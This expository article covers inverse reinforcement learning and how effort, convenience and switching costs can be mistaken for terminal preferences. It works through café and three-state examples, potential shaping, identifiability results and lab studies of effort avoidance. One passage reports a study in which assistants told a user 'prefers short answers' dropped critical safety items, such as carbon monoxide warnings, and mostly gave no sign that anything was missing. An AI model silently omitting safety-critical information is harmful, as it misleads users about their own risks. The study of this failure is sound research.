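# Separating effort and convenience costs from terminal preferences in learned rewards

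## How a reward is learned from behaviour and where effort enters

Many computer systems infer what people want from what they do. A recommender system learns from clicks, a route planner from past trips, and a household robot from watching someone tidy a kitchen. But what a person does depends both on how much they value a result and on how hard it is to reach. Someone who eats at the nearest café every day may love the food or may just dislike walking, and a log of their lunches would look the same either way. The value a person puts on an outcome for itself is a terminal preference. What it takes to reach that outcome, such as distance, money, effort or thought, is a path cost. Researchers in machine learning, economics and psychology have all tried to separate the two, because a system that treats convenience as preference will keep supplying whatever used to be easiest, even after the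 alternatives become easy to reach.

### Reward functions and inverse reinforcement learning

The usual way to represent a person's wants in a computer is a reward function, a rule that gives each situation and action a number for how good it is for that person. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, and the computer learns by trial and error which behaviour collects the most reward. Some reward functions are easy to write. Rawat and Rust (2026) give the example of chess in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where a win can count 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Nobody has a similar list of values for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

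In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a learner infers a reward function from the behaviour of a demonstrator. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for observed behaviour that is optimal. They wanted to use IRL to teach machines skills from expert demonstrations and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal or a person, is pursuing. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) uses driving as an example. An engineer specifying good driving by hand would have to decide exactly how much more weight to give a pedestrian than a stop sign, whereas IRL estimates those weights from recordings of people driving.

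A machine could copy the driver, but Ng and Russell preferred to learn the reward function because they thought it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A copied habit is good only where the old circumstances hold, while a reward function should still give guidance on a road that no one demonstrated. This transfer does harm if the learned reward includes the effort required in the old circumstances as though it were part of what the driver valued. The machine then acts on that error in new circumstances where the effort is no longer required.

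Ng and Russell knew that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits all behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. To choose among the candidates, they picked the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out trivial answers, but it doesn't show whether the margin comes from liking or from convenience.

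### Softmax choice

The assumption of optimal behaviour is too strict for people, who sometimes take the worse option, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes. Most work therefore assumes softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which a person picks better options more often but not always. For two options A and B, worth u_A and u_B all told, the chance of picking A is

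P(A) = exp(u_A/σ) / [exp(u_A/σ) + exp(u_B/σ)]

The number σ is the temperature. When it is near zero, the person almost always takes the better option, and when it is very high, they choose almost at random. At temperature 1, a person chooses the better option 73% of the time if its advantage is 1, 88% if it is 2, and 95% if it is 3.

The formula comes from both psychology and economics. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the choice theories of the psychologists Luce and Shepard. Rawat and Rust trace the economists' version to McFadden's 1973 work on one-off choices, which Rust extended in 1987 to choices that unfold over time. Economists assume that the person picks what is best for them for reasons the observer cannot see, whereas IRL researchers often treat the randomness as error. The formula is the same under both interpretations. Softmax is still the default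 in IRL, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the standard model.

Softmax is an approximation, and it has at least one known fault, which is that it gives too much weight to near-duplicate options. Bobu and colleagues showed people a grid with equally short routes to the left and right of an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. For a second group, they added two near-copies of the right-hand route. Softmax predicted that 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. A learner that relies on softmax will attribute prediction errors like this one to the person's values.

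### Two cafés

Suppose café A is 1 block from a person's office and its coffee is worth 5 to them. Café B is 4 blocks away and its coffee is worth 7. Each block of walking subtracts 1 on the same scale, so the net reward is 5 − 1 = 4 for A and 7 − 4 = 3 for B. With softmax choice at temperature 1, the person goes to A 73% of the time.

A learner with no term for walking has to attribute the whole pattern to the coffee, so it fits a value for A that is 1 higher than the value for B. These values match the record perfectly and will keep predicting the 73% correctly as long as neither the office nor the cafés move, so no test on new lunches will expose the mistake. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) warn more generally in *The Inversion Problem* that attention to how well an algorithm predicts behaviour leads people to overlook something comparably important. If the system that learned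 these values could deliver from either café for free, it would bring coffee from A, and the person would get a coffee worth 5 every day instead of one worth 7.

The reason is easiest to see in the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of A divided by the chance of B. Here that is ln(0.73/0.27), which is 1. At temperature 1 the log-odds equal the difference in net worth, so with v for value and c for cost,

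1 = (v_A − v_B) − (c_A − c_B)

This is one equation in two unknowns, the value difference and the cost difference. Their true values here are −2 and −3, but any pair in which the first exceeds the second by 1 fits equally well. If one block costs k, going to A saves 3k, so v_A − v_B = 1 − 3k, and each guess about k gives a different estimate of how much better or worse A's coffee is than B's.

| Assumed cost of one block | What the same 73% then implies |
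|---|---|
| 0 | A's coffee is worth 1 more |
| 1/3 | The two coffees are worth the same |
| 1 (the truth here) | B's coffee is worth 2 more |
| 2 | B's coffee is worth 5 more |

Observing ten thousand lunches would determine the left-hand side of the equation very precisely but leave k as unconstrained as before.

Observing choices at different distances can separate the coffee's value from the cost of walking, which more data from the first situation could not do. Suppose the office moves so that both cafés are 2 blocks away. The walking costs now cancel, whatever the cost per block, and the person picks A only 12% of the time. The log-odds of choosing A are −2, so B's coffee is worth 2 more than A's. Putting −2 into the first equation gives 1 = −2 + 3k, so the cost per block, k, is 1.

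This assumes that the coffee is worth the same after the move and that the temperature is 1 in both places. If the temperature is unknown, the log-odds show which option a person prefers, but they show how strong the preference is only relative to the randomness in that person's choices. Rawat and Rust survey proofs of when a second environment is enough in the general case.

### Costs that can pass for values

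Distance and spending are easier to observe than other costs, because maps record distance and receipts usually record spending. A learner does not know in advance how much a block or a pound matters to someone, but it can include a term for each and look for situations in which distance and spending vary.

Physical effort is easy to confuse with distance. Liu, in *Nature and origins of intuitive psychology in human infants* (2020), describes someone who takes an apple within reach when there is a banana across the room. They may like bananas more, but not enough to get up, or they may like the two fruits equally and take the easier one. Distance alone doesn't determine the effort involved, because climbing five metres is harder than walking five metres on a level floor. A learner that measures only distance will wrongly attribute the effect of extra effort to the person's preference between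 the fruits.

Cognitive effort, the felt burden of demanding thought, can't be measured as a distance, so researchers measure it by what people give up to avoid it. It already shapes how people use AI. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people who handle email at work chose which of two emails they would rather have an AI draft, making 750 comparisons in all. The effort of composing the email predicted their choices (a correlation of 0.60 across 16 invented emails). Urgency did not, yet the same people ranked it first when asked what mattered. Nobody had to send these emails, but the result suggests that a designer cannot identify the effort that drives people's choices just by asking them.

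Time pressure differs from effort and may affect choices in two ways at once. A deadline makes each minute more valuable, which pushes people towards the quick option. It may also make them careless, which makes their choices more random and corresponds to a higher temperature in a softmax model. A learner that allows for only one of these effects will misinterpret the other. *The Inversion Problem* gives the examples of a user who clicks mindlessly and an expert who gets tired. An algorithm that automates a radiologist's work learns the diagnoses made in the moment, but the hospital wants the radiologist's considered judgement.

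Limits of skill and knowledge act more by removing options than by making them less attractive. A person's choice set is the options they could have taken given their skill, strength, time and knowledge, and the learner may be wrong about what it contains. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, fuller bag beside them. A robot that assumes they saw both bags infers that they prefer flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the worst cases the paper simulated, this kind of error pushed the learner towards the opposite of the person's real values.

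False beliefs can also make people's choices differ from their preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, simulated people walking to restaurants on a small map. Someone who sets off for a noodle shop, unaware that it has closed, and ends up at a vegetarian café may still prefer noodles. Their model also allowed for temptation, which is not a cost but can have the same effect on choices. For someone who ate at a doughnut shop on two days out of three, the model gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the vegetarian café, because on one of those two days they seemed to set out for the café and give in to temptation on the way. A model without temptation inferred that they preferred doughnuts.

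The last of these is switching cost, the effort of changing from the current option to another, such as filling in forms, dealing with passwords and comparing options. It acts as a penalty on every option except the current one, whatever the options are worth. A learner that leaves it out will mistake avoiding that effort for a preference for the current option.

### The costs that remain

An assistant should weigh the person's values against the path costs that remain once it does the work. In the café example, free delivery removes the walk, so the assistant should order from B, whose coffee the person values at 7, rather than from A, whose coffee they value at 5. If delivery from B carried a fee as bad for the person as walking 3 blocks, and delivery from A stayed free, B's net value would fall to 4 and the assistant should order from A.

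*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) contains an early statement of the same idea. A robot that watches someone in the morning should learn that the person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. It should then act for the person using its own abilities, which may differ greatly from theirs. In the paper's office example, a human can make two items in total, paperclips or staples, while the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A person who values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48 makes two paperclips when working alone. A robot that copied this would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to that person, when 50 of each would be worth 50.

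However capable the assistant is, the person still has to spend some effort, mainly on checking its work. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models a user who accepts or rejects an AI's proposed edits. The probability of acceptance depends on the gain in value minus a penalty that grows with the size of the edit, because larger edits are harder to check. In one illustration, the gain equals the size of the edit and the penalty is half its square. An edit of size 1 has a gain of 1 and a penalty of 0.5, and the user accepts it 62% of the time. An edit of size 3 has a gain of 3 but a penalty of 4.5, and acceptance falls to 18%. A reward learned without a term for checking would therefore score the larger edit below the smaller one, even though its gain is greater. Zhu and colleagues assumed this penalty and tested it only in simulation, but a few participants in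 the email study gave ease of checking as a reason for wanting a draft.

Users still have to spend effort reading, and current assistants handle this badly. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five models 100 everyday questions about topics such as health, money and safety, and varied only what the assistant remembered about the user. Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" raised the share of answers that left out a critical item from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Across the five models, 78% to 96% of those incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. People who want short answers mostly want to spend less time reading. Their preference is poor evidence that someone with a generator and an attached garage does not care about carbon monoxide. Short answers can also include the critical item. On the generator question,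 the same Gemini model, with the same line in memory, once kept the warning about distance in a 23-word answer.

A path can also be part of the outcome a person wants, as on a scenic walk. Rawat and Rust describe Google Maps data on 110 million trips in which travellers trade distance and hills against scenery, so the same stretch of road can be both a cost and a pleasure. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain why someone had taken a roundabout route to lunch, one of the available explanations was that the person wanted a long walk. In the café equation, if each block is a pleasure worth 0.5, then k is −0.5, and the same 73% implies that A's coffee is worth 2.5 more than B's. When the person chose B, they would be going for the walk, so a free delivery from B would bring them the worse coffee without the walk.

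## What theory says choices can reveal about costs and goals

The café example left one unknown, the cost of walking one block. Behaviour over many steps leaves more unknowns, because a reward on the way to a goal can have the same effect on behaviour as a reward at the goal. Economists and computer scientists have worked out exactly which reward functions produce the same behaviour, and what else a learner must know or observe to tell a path cost from a terminal preference.

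### Reward functions that produce the same behaviour

In the standard model of behaviour over time, a person in state s takes action a and receives a reward r(s,a). They then move to state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). These probabilities are called the dynamics of the environment. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts now. With β = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the next step is worth 9 now.

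Now take any function h that gives a number to each state, and define a second reward function:

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ h(s′)p(s′|s,a) − h(s)

The sum runs over every state s′ to which the action might lead. At each step, the new reward r_h is r plus the discounted average of h in the next state, minus h in the current state. Whatever h is, a person with the reward function r_h behaves exactly like a person with r.

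A path through three states shows why. On the first step, the change adds β times h of the second state and subtracts h of the first. On the second step, it adds β times h of the third state and subtracts h of the second, all multiplied by β because it comes a step later. The two terms for the second state cancel. The same happens at every later step, leaving only minus h of the first state. Every plan that starts there loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Subtracting the same number from the value of every option also leaves softmax choice probabilities unchanged.

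Ng, Harada and Russell described this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), and it is now called potential shaping. They wanted to give learning machines hints along the way without changing which behaviour was best. Economists Rust, in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar, in 2002, asked what a record of choices over time could reveal about the payoffs behind them, and found that it left the same freedom in what those payoffs could be. Rawat and Rust connect the two lines of work in their survey.

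Conversely, for softmax choice with known dynamics and a known discount factor, two reward functions give the same choice probabilities only if they differ by potential shaping (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*). The function h is therefore the only ambiguity, but it is a large one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain its size by counting. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards to learn, but behaviour supplies only 300 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 free numbers, one for each state, however long the learner watches.

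Rawat and Rust point out that a learner can fit every choice perfectly by scoring each action by the logarithm of how often the person takes it. The resulting reward function is little more than a copy of the person's habits. It makes frequent actions rewarding in themselves and gives future rewards no role in the person's choices. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly make a similar assumption, that the demonstrator does not look ahead.

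### A goal that pays nothing

A small example shows how potential shaping can make effort look like value. A person starts in state s0 and can reach a goal, G, in two steps, passing through s1. In s0 and s1 the person can stay, for a reward of 0, or go, for a reward of −1, which represents the effort. Being at G gives a reward of 1 in every period, and β is 0.9.

Staying at G forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Walking to G is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 from s1 and −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 from s0. Never moving is worth 0, so the person walks to G.

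If h(G) = 10 and h = 0 in the other two states, the reward at G becomes 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, and the reward for going from s1 to G becomes −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The reward for going from s0 to s1 is still −1, and the reward for staying in either state is still 0. A person with this reward function gets nothing from being at G but greatly enjoys the last step. The total discounted reward for going is still 8 from s1 and 6.2 from s0, so they walk to G just as before.

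Suppose an assistant can now carry the person from s0 straight to G, and setting out still has a reward of −1. Staying is worth 0 under both reward functions, while going is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 under the first and −1 under the second. The assistant should therefore carry a person who has the first reward function and leave a person who has the second at s0, but no record of the person's earlier walks could show which one they have.

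Other values of h(G) describe other people who would all have walked to G in the same way.

| h(G) | Reward per period at G | Reward for going from s1 | Worth of the ride from s0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2 | −10 | 17 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | −1 |

The person in the first row values the goal twice as much as the person in the second and finds the last step ten times as hard. Their records are identical, but the ride is worth more than twice as much to the first person.

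The mistake about the ride depends on how the learner stores the reward. In the example, it attached the 8 to the action of going from s1. If it had attached the 8 to arriving at G, adjusted for the state the person came from, the ride would have earned it too, and both reward functions would have favoured going. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish two sources of ambiguity. Potential shaping in the strict sense causes problems when the discount factor changes. The freedom to move reward between an action's possible results, while keeping its average the same, causes problems when the dynamics change. The person had never gone from s0 to G in one step, so their record could not show which way of storing the reward was right.

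### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually choose among rewards that explain the same choices equally well by assuming they know the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. Kang's proof that this assumption is enough has three steps. First, the log-odds of each action against the anchor give the difference in total value between the two. Second, the anchor's known reward and how often the person takes it determine the value of each state. Third, subtracting the discounted value of the next state from an action's total value leaves the action's immediate reward.

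In the example, knowing that staying in s0 and s1 gives a reward of 0 does not help, because both reward functions agree on that. The learner needs an anchor at G. Suppose the person can also leave G permanently, with a reward of 0 for leaving and 0 afterwards. The second reward function would have to assign −10 to leaving to produce the same behaviour as the first, so a learner that knows the true reward for leaving is 0 can reject the second function.

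Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised fiction, by Lee and colleagues, that relies on an exit of this kind. A reader can stop at any episode, and the researchers set the payoff of stopping to 0. This let them separate the current episode's value to readers, minus the cost of access, from the value readers expect from later episodes.

An anchor has to be something that somebody knows. Kang calls it "a normalization, not a restriction", whereas Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous", but they are talking about different uses. A wrong anchor never worsens the fit to the choices already observed, so Kang is right that it rules out no behaviour. It can still make predictions about a new environment wrong. Suppose leaving G costs 2, in forms and phone calls, and the learner assumes it is free. The reward function that fits then has h(G) = −2. The reward at G appears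 to be 1.2 a period instead of 1, the last step appears to cost 2.8 instead of 1, and a ride to G looks 1.8 better than it is. The learner has mistaken a switching cost for a liking for the place, and nothing in the data would reveal the error.

### Changing the environment

Cao and colleagues prove that a person's behaviour in two environments determines their reward function up to an added constant if the person has the same reward function in both, chooses by softmax in both, and the environments differ sufficiently. The environments differ sufficiently if no two functions of the state, both varying from state to state, have shaping terms that match for every state and action across the two environments. If such functions existed, a learner could combine a wrong reward function with wrong state values and still explain the person's choices in both environments.

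A change is informative when it separates the last step from the goal. The ride does this, since a person who values G will take it and a person who only enjoys the last step will not. Many other changes would not distinguish the two people. If roadworks made the step from s0 to s1 fail half the time, for example, both would respond in the same way, because h is 0 in both states.

A change in patience can also do this. Suppose the person starts to value the next period half as much as the current one, so β falls to 0.5. Under the first reward function, G is now worth 2 and going from s1 is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, so a person in s0 would rather stay. Under the second, going from s1 still gives an immediate reward of 8, so a person in s0 sets out. To use this, the learner has to know both discount factors and be sure that nothing about the person changed except their patience.

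The inferred reward is less reliable when the environments differ only slightly. Cao and colleagues warn that errors in the estimated choice probabilities can grow when the learner solves for the reward. In the example, suppose going from s0 leads to G only 1% of the time and to s1 otherwise. The value of going from s0 then differs by just 0.09 between the two reward functions, compared with 9 when the ride is certain to reach G. A learner would need a very long record of choices to detect the smaller difference. When possible, it is better for an assistant to offer the ride once or twice and see whether the person takes it.

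Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go further and let the learner design the environments. In their strongest version, the learner decides where every action leads. It first finds the best and worst states by pairing states off and letting the person stay in one or switch to the other. A single environment can hold many pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates. For every other state, the learner then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the person finds both options equally attractive. If staying in a state is as attractive as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, that state scores 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the error allowed.

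Nobody can rearrange a person's world that freely, so Amin and Singh also simulated a learner that could only add walls to a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to the simulated agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in the learned rewards stayed above 5 even for the best method they tried. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error was 0.27. With 25 mazes chosen at random, it was 0.97 for the better of two methods.

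These results assume that rewards belong to states and that actions have no cost, so they leave out effort and convenience costs. If someone stays in whichever of two rooms they are already in, Amin and Singh's method would imply that the rooms are equally good. But the person may prefer one room and find moving too much of a nuisance.

A well-known success in transferring learned rewards depends on the same restriction. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged ant. After the researchers disabled two of its legs, an ant trained to imitate the demonstrations failed completely, while an ant with a learned reward function worked out how to crawl. The proof that this method can recover a transferable reward requires a deterministic environment and a reward that depends only on the state. Kang shows that the ambiguity returns once rewards may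 depend on actions, as effort costs do.

### Starting from known goals

Another possibility is to assume the goals and learn the costs. In *On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans*, Morales, Pozanco and colleagues (2024) take a set of plans with known starting points, goals and dynamics, and look for action costs that would make every plan the lowest-cost way to reach its goal. Such costs may not exist. In their example, one traveller going from A to B passes through C, and another going from A to C passes through B. The first route has the lowest cost only if A to C plus C to B costs no more than A to B. The second does only if A to B plus B to C costs no more than A to C. Together, these conditions require the trips from B to C and from C to B to have a total cost of zero or less, which is impossible if every trip has a positive cost. At least one traveller must have had another reason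 for the detour or made a mistake.

Morales and colleagues therefore settle for costs that make as many of the plans as possible lowest-cost. On a simulated grid with 10 plans to explain, their method found costs that did this for 81% of the plans, compared with 27% when every move cost the same. With 1,000 plans, both figures were 37%. A planning program generated the plans, many of which were conflicting or wasteful, so these results are weak evidence of how consistent real people are.

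If every plan in the data reaches a known goal, the learner can infer that one route is harder than another, but not whether the goal was worth the trouble. To infer that, it needs to see cases in which someone gave up or never set out.

### Entry costs, running costs and scrap value

Economists face the same problem when they study why firms enter and leave markets. *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2014) shows that the usual data cannot separate a firm's entry cost, the fixed cost it pays each year to stay, and the scrap value it recovers when it leaves.

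Suppose a firm pays 30 to enter a market, starts trading a year later, pays 4 a year in fixed costs and recovers 10 when it closes. With a discount factor of β = 0.9, it makes the same decisions as a firm that pays 21 to enter and 5 a year in fixed costs, and recovers nothing when it closes. The second firm saves 9 at entry, but it pays 1 more each year and gives up the 10 at closing. The present value of those losses is 9 however long it stays. This is potential shaping with h = 10 for being in the market and 0 for being outside it.

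Researchers often set the scrap value, which is what a firm recovers when it exits, to zero so that they can estimate the other costs. An estimated entry cost of 21 is then the real entry cost minus the discounted scrap value. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki show that treating such estimates as real costs can get even the direction of a policy's effect wrong. A similar problem arises when a person keeps a subscription for years. Signing up may have been easy, they may enjoy the service, or cancelling may be a chore, and the dates on which people join and leave cannot fully separate these explanations.

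### Predictions that survive

A learner does not always need the true reward function. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, ask which predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the observed choices. This is generally true of predictions about adding known amounts to payoffs or subtracting them, but not of predictions about changed dynamics.

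The formula for r_h explains both results. If a city charges a toll of 2 on some step, the toll lowers r and r_h by the same amount. The two rewards still differ by the same shaping term, and the dynamics haven't changed, so they still produce the same behaviour. If the dynamics change, the learner's reward still contains a shaping term built from the old probabilities, which no longer cancels along the new paths.

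An assistant that takes over some of the work poses a harder problem than a toll, because it removes some or all of a cost whose size the learner does not know. The table applies three changes to the two reward functions from the example.

| Change | Worth of going under the first reward function | Worth of going under the second |
|---|---|---|
| A toll of 2 on the step from s1 | 6 | 6 |
| Whatever the person feels on the step from s1 falls by half | 8.5 | 4 |
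| A ride from s0 to G | 8 | −1 |

A learner with partial information can still make some correct predictions about new dynamics. If it is given only that staying in s0 and staying in s1 each give a reward of 0, then h must be 0 in both states, and the learner can correctly predict how people will respond to roadworks between them, but not who will want the ride. Before relying on a learned reward, a designer can therefore check whether predictions about the planned change depend on the part of the reward that the data did not determine.

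### When the person may also be irrational

The discussion so far has assumed a known rule for how the person turns a reward function into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They split an explanation of behaviour into two parts, a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. A perfectly rational person, a procrastinator and a person who always does the opposite of what is good for them have different planners. The learner observes only the behaviour and has to infer both parts.

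Many pairs of planner and reward function fit the same behaviour perfectly, and some are absurd. In one, the person is fully rational and wants only to do exactly what they do at each moment. In another, they have the opposite preferences and always choose the worst option. In a third, they want nothing, and their planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function. Someone who walks to the nearest café might love it, might hate it and choose it for that reason, or might go there automatically without wanting anything.

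Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere, does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. A program for the simplest pair that fits the behaviour can also generate that behaviour, and a few extra lines turn a description of the behaviour into any of the three absurd pairs. The program for each absurd pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest pair. The true pair may well need a longer program than any of them, because it contains information that the behaviour lacks, namely which choices were mistakes.

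This argument shows that behaviour and a bias towards simplicity are not enough to infer preferences, so the learner also needs some assumption about what counts as a mistake. It does not rule out inferring preferences with such an assumption, which might be modest. For example, the learner could assume that a choice someone immediately regrets is less likely to reflect what they wanted. Skalse and Abate mention that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner and the reward function from data in two separate steps and ran into considerable practical difficulties.

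### The objection that a cost is just another preference

A dislike of walking is itself a preference, and the reward function already includes it as a −1. An economist might therefore see nothing to separate, and net reward is all a learner needs while the environment stays the same. But once an assistant can make the walking unnecessary, two people who behave identically may want opposite things from the assistant, as in the three-state example. The assistant then has to distinguish the cost of walking from the person's goal to know what to do.

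The objection also doesn't cover limits on the choice set. If a person can't reach a jar on a high shelf, a learner can account for their choices by giving the jar a very low reward, but its predictions will fail once the person has a ladder.

The objection is stronger when the effort is part of the point, as in climbing a mountain that has a cable car. A learner can still get some evidence by watching who takes the cable car, but behaviour cannot settle the case of someone who rides up every day and says they want to climb. Climbing may be a real cost to this person, so that the cable car gives them what they want, or they may give in to laziness each morning and be better off without the cable car. Both explanations fit the rides equally well. The two-environment theorem cannot decide between them, because it assumes that the person's choices follow their reward function apart from random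 noise. The economist's objection and Armstrong and Mindermann's problem are the same problem in this case, because someone has to decide whether a dislike of effort counts as part of what the person wants.

### What a wrong model of the person does

No model of human choice is exactly right, and Skalse and Abate prove a series of results about how wrong one can be before the learned reward becomes misleading. If a person chooses by softmax and the environment stays the same, every reward function that fits their choices ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order, so the ambiguity in h is harmless.

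A learner that assumes the wrong softmax temperature can still rank ways of behaving correctly. If hurry makes someone more random in all their choices, a learner that assumes their usual temperature infers a reward function that is too small by a constant factor, which doesn't change the ranking. This is the only error about the person that a learner using softmax can make if the whole ranking has to be right. It does not cover someone who is careful in the morning and careless at night, because their temperature varies from state to state. If the learner needs only the best way of behaving, the person may depart from softmax in any way, provided that they sometimes take every action and take the best one most often.

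Unmodelled effort can break even the looser condition that the best action is the most frequent one. This happens when a tired person mostly takes the easy option although another would serve their terminal preferences better. Learners that assume perfectly optimal behaviour are even more fragile, since Skalse and Abate find that there is no error in the model of the person that these learners are guaranteed to tolerate.

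Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all ways of behaving in the same order. If a learner fits a reward function in one environment and uses it in another with even slightly different dynamics, some of the reward functions that fit the original behaviour will be at distance 1, the maximum, from each other in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes slightly.

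In the three-state example, suppose again that going from s0 leads to G only 1% of the time. With h(G) = 1,000, the fitted reward function gives a reward of 899 for the last step and −99 for each period at G. It predicts the original walks perfectly, but the 1% chance of skipping the last step now makes staying at s0 the better choice. However small the change in dynamics, a large enough h(G) reverses the answer. The theorem describes the worst reward function that fits, and a learner with a rough bound on the size of rewards would reject this one.

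A related result shows that a small error about behaviour can lead to a large error about rewards. In any model where choices vary smoothly with rewards, two people can behave almost identically and still have reward functions that are nearly the maximum distance apart on Skalse and Abate's measure. This happens when someone is close to indifferent. For example, a person who picks café A 50.1% of the time and one who picks it 49.9% of the time have opposite but weak preferences. The measure ignores how strong a preference is, so it places them far apart even though confusing them would do little harm in a choice between cafés.

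These theorems give guarantees and worst cases. For typical errors, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who tried several models of human bias from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the learned reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. So even a rough independent measure of how much people dislike effort should help a learner.

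## Laboratory experiments on what people give up to avoid effort

In the everyday choices a learner observes, the value of a result is mixed with the effort of getting it. Psychologists can separate the two in a laboratory by offering two options that lead to the same result and differ only in how much thought they take. A steady preference for one option must then come from the difference in effort. Psychologists can also adjust the pay for the easier option until a person has no preference between the two. The difference in pay then measures, in money, how much that person wants to avoid the extra effort.

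### Choosing between two decks

Psychologists long assumed that people avoid mental effort just as they avoid physical effort, but hardly anyone had tested this directly. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) did so in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, using a method they called the demand selection task.

A participant sees two decks of cards on a screen and takes a card from either one. The card shows a number in blue or purple. If it is blue, the participant says whether the number is less than 5, and if it is purple, whether it is even. Each participant makes 500 of these choices, and nobody tells them that the decks differ. In one deck, 90% of cards have the same colour as the card before, so the participant can mostly keep applying the same rule. In the other deck, the colour changes 90% of the time, so the participant usually has to change rules, which takes attention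 and slows people down.

In an experiment by Kool and colleagues, 43 participants took 68% of their cards from the easier deck, and 36 of them chose it more often than the other. They had all been told that the session would last an hour however fast they worked, so they had no reason to expect that choosing the easier deck would let them finish early. Fourteen people made more errors on the easier deck, yet they chose it 80% of the time. Twelve people said afterwards that they had never noticed the colours changing more often in one deck than in the other, and they chose the easier deck 71% of the time.

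A few participants seemed to prefer the harder deck. Kool and colleagues suspected that these people liked one colour or one side of the screen, so in a later version they changed the look and position of the two options for each of eight runs. None of the 37 people tested in that version showed a strong preference for the harder option. A learner with data only from the first version could have mistaken a preference for the left side of the screen for a preference for hard thinking.

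In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* (2019), Patzelt, Kool and colleagues ran a shorter version online with 811 people. On average, participants chose the easier option 65% of the time. The standard deviation was 18 percentage points, so people within one standard deviation of the average chose it between 47% and 83% of the time, and those at the low end of that range took the harder option slightly more often than the easier one.

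Differences in skill may explain some of this spread. In one of Kool and colleagues' experiments, with 19 people, those who slowed down most when the rules changed in a separate test also avoided rule changes most (a correlation of 0.54). But in Patzelt and colleagues' much larger sample, people with higher IQ scores avoided the harder option slightly more (a correlation of 0.21). They may have worked out sooner which option was easier. Either way, a learner can't assume that more able people will mind effort less.

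The size of the preference also depends on the task. When Kool and colleagues offered subtraction problems with or without carrying, people chose those without 73% of the time. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice* (2024), 50 people could either follow a colour cue or judge quantities, and they chose the colour cue 87% of the time.

### Putting a price on mental effort

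How often people avoid a task shows that they dislike it, but not how much they would give up to avoid it. In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) measured that amount in dollars, using a method called effort discounting. Participants did the N-back task, in which they saw letters one at a time and pressed a button when a letter matched the one N places earlier. The 1-back requires remembering only the previous letter, while the 4-back requires keeping the last four in order and updating the list with every new letter.

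After practising each level, participants chose between repeating the 1-back for $1 and repeating a harder level for $2. The offer for the 1-back then rose by 50 cents if they chose the harder level or fell by 50 cents if they chose the 1-back. Each later change was half the size of the one before. After six choices, the offer was close to the person's indifference point, the amount at which the two options were equally attractive. Participants knew that they would have to carry out one of their choices, picked at random, for real money.

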